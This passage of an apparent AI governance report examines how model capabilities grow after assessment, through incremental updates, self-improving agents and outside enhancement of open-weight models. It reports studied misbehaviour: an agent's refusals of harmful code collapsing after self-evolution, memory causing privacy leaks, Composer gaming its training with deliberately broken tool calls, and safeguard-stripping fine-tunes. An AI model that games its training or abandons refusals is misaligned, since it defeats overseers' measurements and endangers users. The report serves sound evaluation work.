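Outside monitoring of this kind depends on access. Under the European code, companies must give enough independent testers free access to the most capable version of their model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally can't delay publication of the testers' results by more than 30 business days. Someone who tests only the public product, as SecureBio did, can see changes in the filters but may not be able to tell whether the model behind them has improved.

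### How small updates escape the rules

The European code refers to "material" changes, California's law to "substantial" ones and Anthropic's policy to "significant" ones, but none of them sets a numerical threshold. There is a case for leaving the word vague, since no list of thresholds would have covered every new tool or product, and Anthropic's old 4x rule didn't require a full assessment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite its large gain in programming. However, the person who interprets the word usually has a launch waiting on the decision, and each update in a series can be too small to qualify on its own.

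This happened to Larch, the invented model, which crossed its threshold after changes in April, June and September that added 2 points each. If the company had required a full assessment after any single change of at least 3 points, none of these would have triggered one. If it had applied the 3-point limit to the total gain since January's assessment, the June update would have brought the total to 4 points and triggered an assessment a month before the scheduled one.

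Anthropic's old 4x rule accounted for small updates that add up, because it measured growth in effective compute from the last full assessment. If each monthly update multiplies effective compute by 1.2, the total grows almost ninefold in a year. The rule would have required a full assessment at the eighth update, when growth passes 4x.

Comparing each version only with the one before also makes growth hard to detect. In the earlier example with 200 shared tasks, two versions got different results on 16% of the tasks. At that rate, a company needs about 2,500 shared tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, but only about 100 for a 10-point gain. Five updates of 2 points each could therefore go undetected in honest tests, while a comparison with the original version would show the combined 10-point gain.

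Updates can strengthen each other, so adding up their measured gains isn't enough either. A new tool and a larger inference budget might each add 1 point alone but 8 together, because the model needs long runs to make good use of the tool. AISI's hacking tests suggest that this can happen, since extra tokens rarely helped until newer models had software that summarised their earlier work. A company therefore has to test the current product, with every tool and setting customers now have, against the version it last assessed.

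Anthropic's current rule compares a new model with any model whose risks the company has analysed publicly, including in a system card. If every release comes with such an analysis, each one raises the baseline for judging whether the next is significantly more capable, so a series of small improvements could add up without any of them counting as significant. The regular Risk Reports reduce this problem because they must cover every released model, however small its improvement.

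The European code may have a similar gap. A company can skip some of the work for a new model by comparing it with a safe reference model, and the code doesn't clearly prevent the new model from later becoming a reference itself. If ten models were each approved this way and each was a point stronger than the last, the tenth could be 10 points above the only model that outsiders had tested. The code does require a wide margin for measurement error, which makes such a chain harder to justify. Requiring outside tests of every reference model would prevent it.

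A company can replace the vague word with a rule of its own:

1. Run a short set of tests before every change to the weights, tools or inference budget, and on the live product each month.
2. Compare the results with the last full assessment, and never with a later, lighter test.
3. Do a full assessment when the gain on any dangerous capability reaches a fixed limit.
4. Do one as well when an outsider's result beats the company's own best score by that amount.
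5. Do one after six months in any case.

The limit has to fit inside the safety margin, like the limit on changes between a checkpoint and the released model. With a limit of 5 points, as in that example, the short tests need about 400 shared tasks to detect the gain reliably. The company also has to keep the old version running, or at least keep its answers and exact settings, so it can still make the comparison months later. If the old test has become too easy by then, testers need to run a harder one on both versions, which they can't do if the company has deleted the old version.

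## Assessing systems that keep learning after deployment

Some AI systems improve through their own work, without an update from the developer. Launch reviews miss this growth because it happens without a new launch. In the Larch example, the invented model got a memory and more working time in June, for a single combined gain of 2 points. A real memory could keep adding points for as long as customers used it.

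### What the system changes

The simplest way for an agent to learn is to keep notes. Its scaffold saves a record of each task, then adds the most relevant records to the prompt when a similar task comes up. The weights stay the same. An assessor can copy the notes as they stand on a given day and run the dangerous capability tests twice, once with the notes and once without. The agent must not be able to add notes during the tests, or it will learn from the tests too.

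A skill library holds programs instead of prose. An agent that has worked out how to scan a network, for example, can save its script and run it again later. An assessor can save a copy of the library, test the agent with and without it, and check the programs for flaws. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that agents building their own tools created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases.

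Some agents rewrite their own prompts or scaffold. Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), makes new tools for itself while working on a task. An assessor needs to save every version of such an agent's code and test the strongest, which may not be the newest.

Continual training changes the weights themselves. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on how customers respond to the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that pace, it would release 144 checkpoints during a month-long assessment. A safety team could save every checkpoint and run short tests on each, but by the time a full assessment was finished, customers would no longer be using the model it covered.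 Cursor tests each checkpoint before release to make sure that it hasn't become significantly worse, but a safety team would also need to know whether it had gained dangerous capabilities.

Other companies can buy continual training as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 staff, retrains open-weight models on data from its customers' products. Its customers reportedly include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses the service to improve contract analysis. But most large language models still have fixed weights. One reason, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), is that learning new tasks often makes a model worse at old ones.

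### How much agents have gained

The largest gain comes from an agent that rewrote its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%, with no change to the model's weights.

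The 50% is probably a little too high, because the system used the same test to choose its best agent. But that agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a programming test not used in that run, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues found that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. A developer should therefore test each new model in the scaffolds that earlier models wrote for themselves, since users will have those scaffolds on the first day.

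An agent in ordinary use rarely has an automatic test to grade each change to its code. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) studied agents in a setting closer to daily work. The agents solved 200 visual puzzles based on 25 rules, with each rule appearing in eight different puzzles. Wrong answers and requests for worked examples used up a budget. The researchers then stopped the learning and tested each agent on new puzzles, some with the same 25 rules and some with unfamiliar ones. They compared each agent with a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. The share saved is (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀, where *U* is the budget the experienced agent used and *U*₀ is the budget the wiped copy used.

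| What the agent learned with | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes (Qwen3.5-9B) | −1% | −1% |
| Notes, with instructions to save a program for each rule (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 74% | 7%, within noise of zero |
| Changes to the weights (Qwen3.5-9B) | 57% | 29% |

The instructions made a large difference. Without them, GLM-5.3 Flash saved only 25% on familiar rules, averaged over three runs. The model had written down every rule, but its scaffold showed it just six notes per puzzle and chose them before the puzzle's rule was available. The scaffold included the right note on 40 of 154 occasions.

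In the last row, the small Qwen model learned to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash's moves and then solved about half of the 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Before training it had solved 18 in the same scaffold and 31 in a simpler one, so part of the gain came from learning to use the scaffold.

If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, an agent that has kept notes on months of data entry is unlikely to have become better at hacking, while one that does authorised penetration testing may well have. Training the weights, by contrast, can improve skills outside the training tasks, so a developer has to retest every dangerous capability even when the training data look harmless. This evidence comes from one small model solving puzzles, and nobody has published the same experiment with a frontier model and dangerous tasks.

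Frontier models have also gained from experience, but unevenly. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents series of related jobs in six fields. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names, which change halfway through. The benchmark measures

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

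An agent that scores 40 out of 100 when fresh and 55 with experience has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The best average gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the prompt. More elaborate memory methods did worse. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, at $18 a run, but only 8.6%, at $63 a run, with the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each job.

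A 27-billion-parameter model has edited its own weights without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model's best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build up, and in five of the eight reported sessions the model ended by withdrawing its edit. Nobody appears to have replicated the result.

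These results give some support to the view that gains from experience have so far been narrow. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) sets professional tasks in five levels that build on one another, and the best system finished all five levels in only 23.3% of tasks, though this pass rate also reflects how hard the work is. But a developer would be wrong to set expected growth at zero. Averages hide large gains in single fields. Claude Code gained 65% in sales forecasting, while no system learned much from a set of medical studies. The puzzle experiments also show that a few sentences of instruction can make a useless memory valuable, so some of the missing growth is due to poor elicitation.

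### Changes in behaviour

A learning agent can also become less safe without becoming more capable. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save the strategies it found. With those strategies, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before the three rounds. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

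The fall in refusals is enough to explain the rise in successes, because the agent now complied with 45.6% of requests instead of 0.6%, and fewer than half of those succeeded. A tester who counted only successes could mistake the rise for a large gain in skill. Testing a helpful-only model with and without the saved strategies would show whether they had added any capability.

Tracking a system over time can also mistake changes in its tasks for effects of its learning. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its safety violations increased over the months, but so did those of an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved the memory at several points and asked the same questions each time, with and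 without it. Violations caused by memory still rose with experience, even though nobody was attacking the system. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant at a medical practice answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another's records.

These changes don't seem to correct themselves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes testing agents in a simulated household after every 20 steps of harmless experience. The success rate of attacks on them soon rose and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety fell further, so the levelling off wasn't a reliable sign that the decline had ended.

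Training the weights also creates problems. At one point Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. The model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a penalty. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions instead. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor found and fixed both problems. An assessor who tested the model before these fixes might have underestimated its abilities, because a model that asks a question instead of acting scores zero on most hacking tests.

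### Testing fresh and experienced copies

An assessment of a learning system has to cover what it may become over its period of use:

1. Save the fresh system, including its weights, notes, skills and scaffold code.
2. Let several copies work through realistic tasks in different orders, and save each copy after 50, 100, 200 and 400 tasks. Give at least one copy tasks close to the danger, such as authorised hacking, because an attacker would choose the most useful experience.
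3. Run the same dangerous capability tests on the fresh and saved copies, with learning switched off and with equal tools and token budgets. Count refusals separately.
4. Plot score against experience, and extend the curve to the amount of work a copy will do before the next assessment.
5. If the curve approaches the alert threshold, limit the memory, reset it or add safeguards before any copy gets that far.

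The comparison in step 3 is practical. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs personal assistants through 204 tasks with their retained experience switched on and off. The tests have to stay the same throughout, and the agent must not be able to influence them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a record of every accepted update may not reveal a gradual change if the standard for accepting updates has changed too.

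Suppose the strongest copy scores 31, 34, 37 and 40 at the four points, customers give each copy 500 tasks a month, and the alert threshold is 50. Each doubling of experience has added 3 points. If that pattern continues, the copy will reach 50 after about 4,000 tasks, or eight months. If the gains instead continue at their latest rate of 3 points per 200 tasks, it will reach 50 after about 1,070 tasks, or just over two months. The data can't rule out the second case, so a careful developer would reset the memory at least every two months, and more often to allow for measurement error.

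Resetting works only if the developer controls what the agent has learned. A customer who keeps a backup of the notes or skills can reload it after a reset. When the weights have changed, the developer has to restore an earlier checkpoint. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends saving versions of both memories and checkpoints, and recording rollbacks of each separately.

A reset also deletes useful things the system has learned. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, claims that freezing a system isn't safer, because the world changes around it and its behaviour gets worse until someone intervenes. This is a fair objection to freezing a system for years, but a weaker one to limiting its memory near a dangerous threshold, where the worry is that the system will become too capable.

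### Why one assessment no longer covers every copy

Two customers who start with the same agent on the same day will have different agents a few months later, because each copy has learned from different work. Even the order of the work can change the result. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers shuffled the tasks, the agents' performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. An assessment of the fresh system therefore describes only the copies' shared starting point.

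Developers can avoid this by having every copy share what it learns. Cursor, for example, continually trains one model for all its users, although it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Sharing may speed up capability growth. When Lenton and colleagues trained one model on the work of two users instead of one, its saving on unfamiliar rules rose from 29% to 40%, but training on the work of four users brought no further gain.

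If the copies do differ, the developer can test a sample of them. Suppose 50 out of 100,000 copies have passed the alert threshold, and all 50 are among the 1,000 that customers use for security work. A random sample of 300 from all 100,000 has a 14% chance of including at least one of the 50, while a sample of 60 from the security group has a 95% chance. The developer should mainly test copies with the most experience in risky fields, and add some random ones in case the danger appears where nobody expected it.

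Testing customers' copies raises a privacy problem, because their memories may contain medical records or a company's source code. With the customer's consent, the developer could run the tests on the customer's own computers and collect only the scores, but its testers couldn't read the failed runs to find out what went wrong. Building experienced copies from simulated customers avoids the privacy problem but leaves out unusual kinds of use, which may be the ones that matter.

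Cost is easier to manage. A long hacking run cost AISI about $10 on average. At that rate, giving 100 tasks to each of 60 copies would cost $60,000, or $720,000 a year if the developer repeated this monthly. The developer could instead give every copy 20 of the tasks, for $12,000, and then give the other 80 only to the copies that did best.

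## Capability growth of open-weight models after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two cases to show that a developer loses the ability to roll back a model when it publishes the weights.

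Retesting an open-weight model after release can lead to a warning but not a recall. The safety margin at release therefore has to cover every enhancement that anyone will apply while the model remains useful.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse a published model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned to disable safeguards already exist. The framework concludes that developers should assess the greatest capability a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. In practice,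 the developer itself fine-tunes the model for harm before release and tests the result. Tse and colleagues work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

### How much outsiders have improved published models

In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had published four months earlier (*s1*, 2025). They fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, and made it think for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The resulting model scored up to 27% higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. On one of these competitions, longer thinking alone raised the fine-tuned model's score from 50% to 57%.

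AI agents can now do much of this work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents four small open-weight base models, which have had pre-training but little else. For each model and each of seven tests, an agent had ten hours on one GPU to find training data, write the code and train the model. Renting the GPU cost at most about $30 each time. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, raised that to 23.2%. In one run, Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write programs and raised its score from 0% to 37%. That run cost $4.62 for the agent and roughly $25 for the GPU.

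These gains look smaller next to the developers' own fine-tuned versions, which averaged 51.1%. The agents had mostly recovered part of what the developers had already achieved. A developer that assesses its finished model needs a margin only for what outsiders can add beyond that, and Rank and colleagues highlight three cases:

| Model and test | Developer's own version | Version trained by an agent |
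|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, function calling | 67% | 89% |
| SmolLM3-3B, function calling | 84% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-4B, graduate-level science | 31% | 33% |

(Function calling means writing a correctly formatted command to another program.) The agents' task was easier than the developers' because they trained each model for a single test instead of for general use, but an attacker may also need only one skill.

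Outsiders can also get more from the same weights as the agents improve. With the same ten hours of GPU time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised the four models' average score by 2.4 points, and Opus 4.6, released five months later, raised it by 15.7. In August 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported scores of 34.1% for Opus 5 and 44.7% for Opus 5 in Locus, a scaffold that the start-up Intology built for AI research. With more computation, Locus produced versions of Qwen3-1.7B that together beat Alibaba's official version across the tests.

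An attacker can improve an open-weight model with another open-weight model instead of a closed one. *RSI-Prime* (2026) used a single base model, Qwen3-4B, and a revised version of the benchmark whose scores aren't comparable with those from March. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 raised Qwen3-4B's score from 15.5% to 53.7%, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 raised it to 39.4%. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines has no account that a company could close.

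All these agent experiments used models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the tests measured a dangerous capability. Fine-tuning the much larger gpt-oss for hacking improved its hacking ability very little. A developer therefore can't infer the size of its safety margin from these results, but it can't assume that outsiders will need an expert team to improve its model either.

### Whether training adds a capability or brings it out

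*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the success of s1 with only 1,000 examples as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. *PostTrainBench* points the same way on most tests. Besides training the base models, Rank and colleagues tried giving them a better prompt, with solved examples and without the special formatting used for chat:

| Test | Base model | Base model, better prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 |
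|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% |
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% |
| Average of all seven tests, weighted | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% |

In maths and programming, a better prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, helped more than ten hours of training did. On science, both methods only brought the models to about the 25% expected from guessing. Function calling is the exception, probably because the test accepts only an exact format, which the models had to learn. Learning that format may count as a small amount of new knowledge.

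The difference matters because a developer can look for latent abilities before it publishes a model, though it will miss some. Qwen2.5's reasoning ability may already have been in its weights when Alibaba released it, but OpenAI had only just shown what o1-preview could do and hadn't published its method, so Alibaba's testers could hardly have tried what Muennighoff and colleagues did four months later.

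Abilities that further training actually adds are even harder to foresee. Someone in 2028 could use a much stronger model to write training examples for a model released in 2026, and no test in 2026 can include those examples. The older model's size limits how much it can learn, but nobody knows where that limit lies for dangerous skills.

### What a fixed budget buys

The price of running a published model tends to fall after release as chips and software improve, so an attacker can make more attempts for the same money. Newer models also do the same job for less, but each is a separate release with its own assessment, so only the falling price of running the old weights counts as growth in the old model's capability.

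In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used about $1,000 of computation to produce a working attack on a web browser with GLM-5.3, which gives an indication of what attackers might spend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one run of up to 100 million tokens on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and each run has a 2% chance of success. The two lower prices in this table are assumptions.

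| Price per run | Runs for $1,000 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| $46 | 21 | 35% |
| $23 | 43 | 58% |
| $11.50 | 86 | 82% |

The model is the same in every row. Falling prices have a weaker effect over a whole set of tasks. Under the power law for repeated attempts, with *b* at 0.2, an attacker who solves 40% of tasks today would solve about 45% after prices halve and 56% after they fall tenfold. For a model it expects people to use for years, a developer could add the 16-point increase from the tenfold drop to its margin.

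Using the price of newer models instead would overestimate this growth. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculates a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, at the developers' advertised prices. (AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.) Treating that 45-fold difference as a fall in the price of running old weights would put the attacker at 65%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also describes progress in new models when it reports that models small enough for a home computer match the performance of frontier models within a year.

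An attacker can also spend the money on training. At the GPU prices in *PostTrainBench* of $2.50 to $3 an hour, $1,000 pays for 33 to 40 ten-hour training runs of a small model on one GPU. A frontier model needs many GPUs at once, so the same budget would pay for much less training.

### When stronger open models arrive

An old model adds little risk once people can download a stronger one. An attacker then has little reason to choose the old model, and most techniques that improve it would also improve the newer one. A stronger model can appear within months. On Epoch AI's general index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 in December 2025, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January and Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

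The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows how soon anyone can download a capability that companies first controlled. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. This rule is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of recalculations. If it must score higher outright, the lag is six months.

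The true gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider than measured. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that companies sometimes hold back their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside hosting companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

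AISI found that open-weight models lag closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. AISI also warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other capabilities, so a safety margin for biological weapons needs a separate estimate.

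Even within hacking, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the model and the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was still far behind the leaders. GLM-5.3 then came closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, GLM-5.3's developer, but an index of many hacking tests in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar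 result, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

An old model can still do harm after a better one is released. AISI calls the risk from publishing a highly capable hacking model "persistent and irreversible". If three open-weight models can help with the same attack, the danger has spread. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable alone. A developer that compares its model only with the last one published never has to account for the total increase.

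Suppose the company behind Larch had published the weights in January, when a skilled user could already reach 55. At 0.6 points a month, Larch would reach the threshold of 60 in September, just over eight months later. If a stronger open-weight model had already passed 60 in July, this would make little difference to an attacker. Otherwise, Larch might be the first model that anyone could download and use for a serious attack. The company would have to choose its margin in January, before it knew which of these would happen.

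An old model can also remain an attacker's best choice after stronger ones appear. A newer model may need hardware the attacker can't afford, or its developer may have removed dangerous biology from the training data. It is reasonable to expect newer models to make an old one irrelevant, but these exceptions make that expectation a poor reason to leave a smaller safety margin.

### Choices before publication

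The simplest option is a larger buffer. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. The earlier allowance of 5x to 20x for enhancements covered only the time until safeguards were ready, but an open-weight model needs an allowance that covers its whole useful life. A larger buffer also leaves some room for enhancement methods nobody has thought of yet. However, it keeps more models from people who would use them well, such as hospitals that want to run a model without sharing their records, or researchers who need to study the weights.

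People disagree about how much that loss should count. Papadatos of SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, stresses the value of open models for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

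Staged release lets a developer learn more about a model before publishing its weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes offering a model through the developer's own servers first, then publishing the weights if the risk proves minimal. Tse and colleagues, relying partly on Z.AI's own account, say the company released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights last.

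All six gains on closed or hosted models in the earlier table appeared within about six months of release, so hosting a model for half a year before publishing its weights might reveal similar gains. The table probably overrepresents quick gains, though, because few people test older models. Users of a hosted model also can't freely change its weights, so their results don't show what fine-tuning will add.

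Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most direct way to limit later growth, because nobody can draw out knowledge that a model never learned. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences and cite studies in which it didn't harm performance on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1% of the model's training compute, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some studies, but one version of it didn't work on gpt-oss. Nobody yet knows whether it can limit hacking ability, which draws on many of the same skills as defending a network. A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Developers have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't help with a model they have already built.

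A developer could instead wait to release a model's weights until closed models of equal capability have a safety record. Companies can still withdraw closed models, so they could respond to any unexpected problems. Tse and colleagues make a related but weaker proposal. They would apply the most demanding tests to open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter tests to models well below it, without asking developers to wait.

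Such a record is hard to rely on because closed models usually run behind filters, with staff watching for misuse. A year without a disaster may show that those protections worked, and the published model won't have them. With a lag of four to seven months, waiting for a full year's record would also mean holding back a finished model for another five to eight months, by which time rivals might have published something better.

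In hacking, a delay helps defenders even if the record itself reveals little. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Each month before a comparable open-weight model appears gives them more time to fix those flaws and get the repairs to users.
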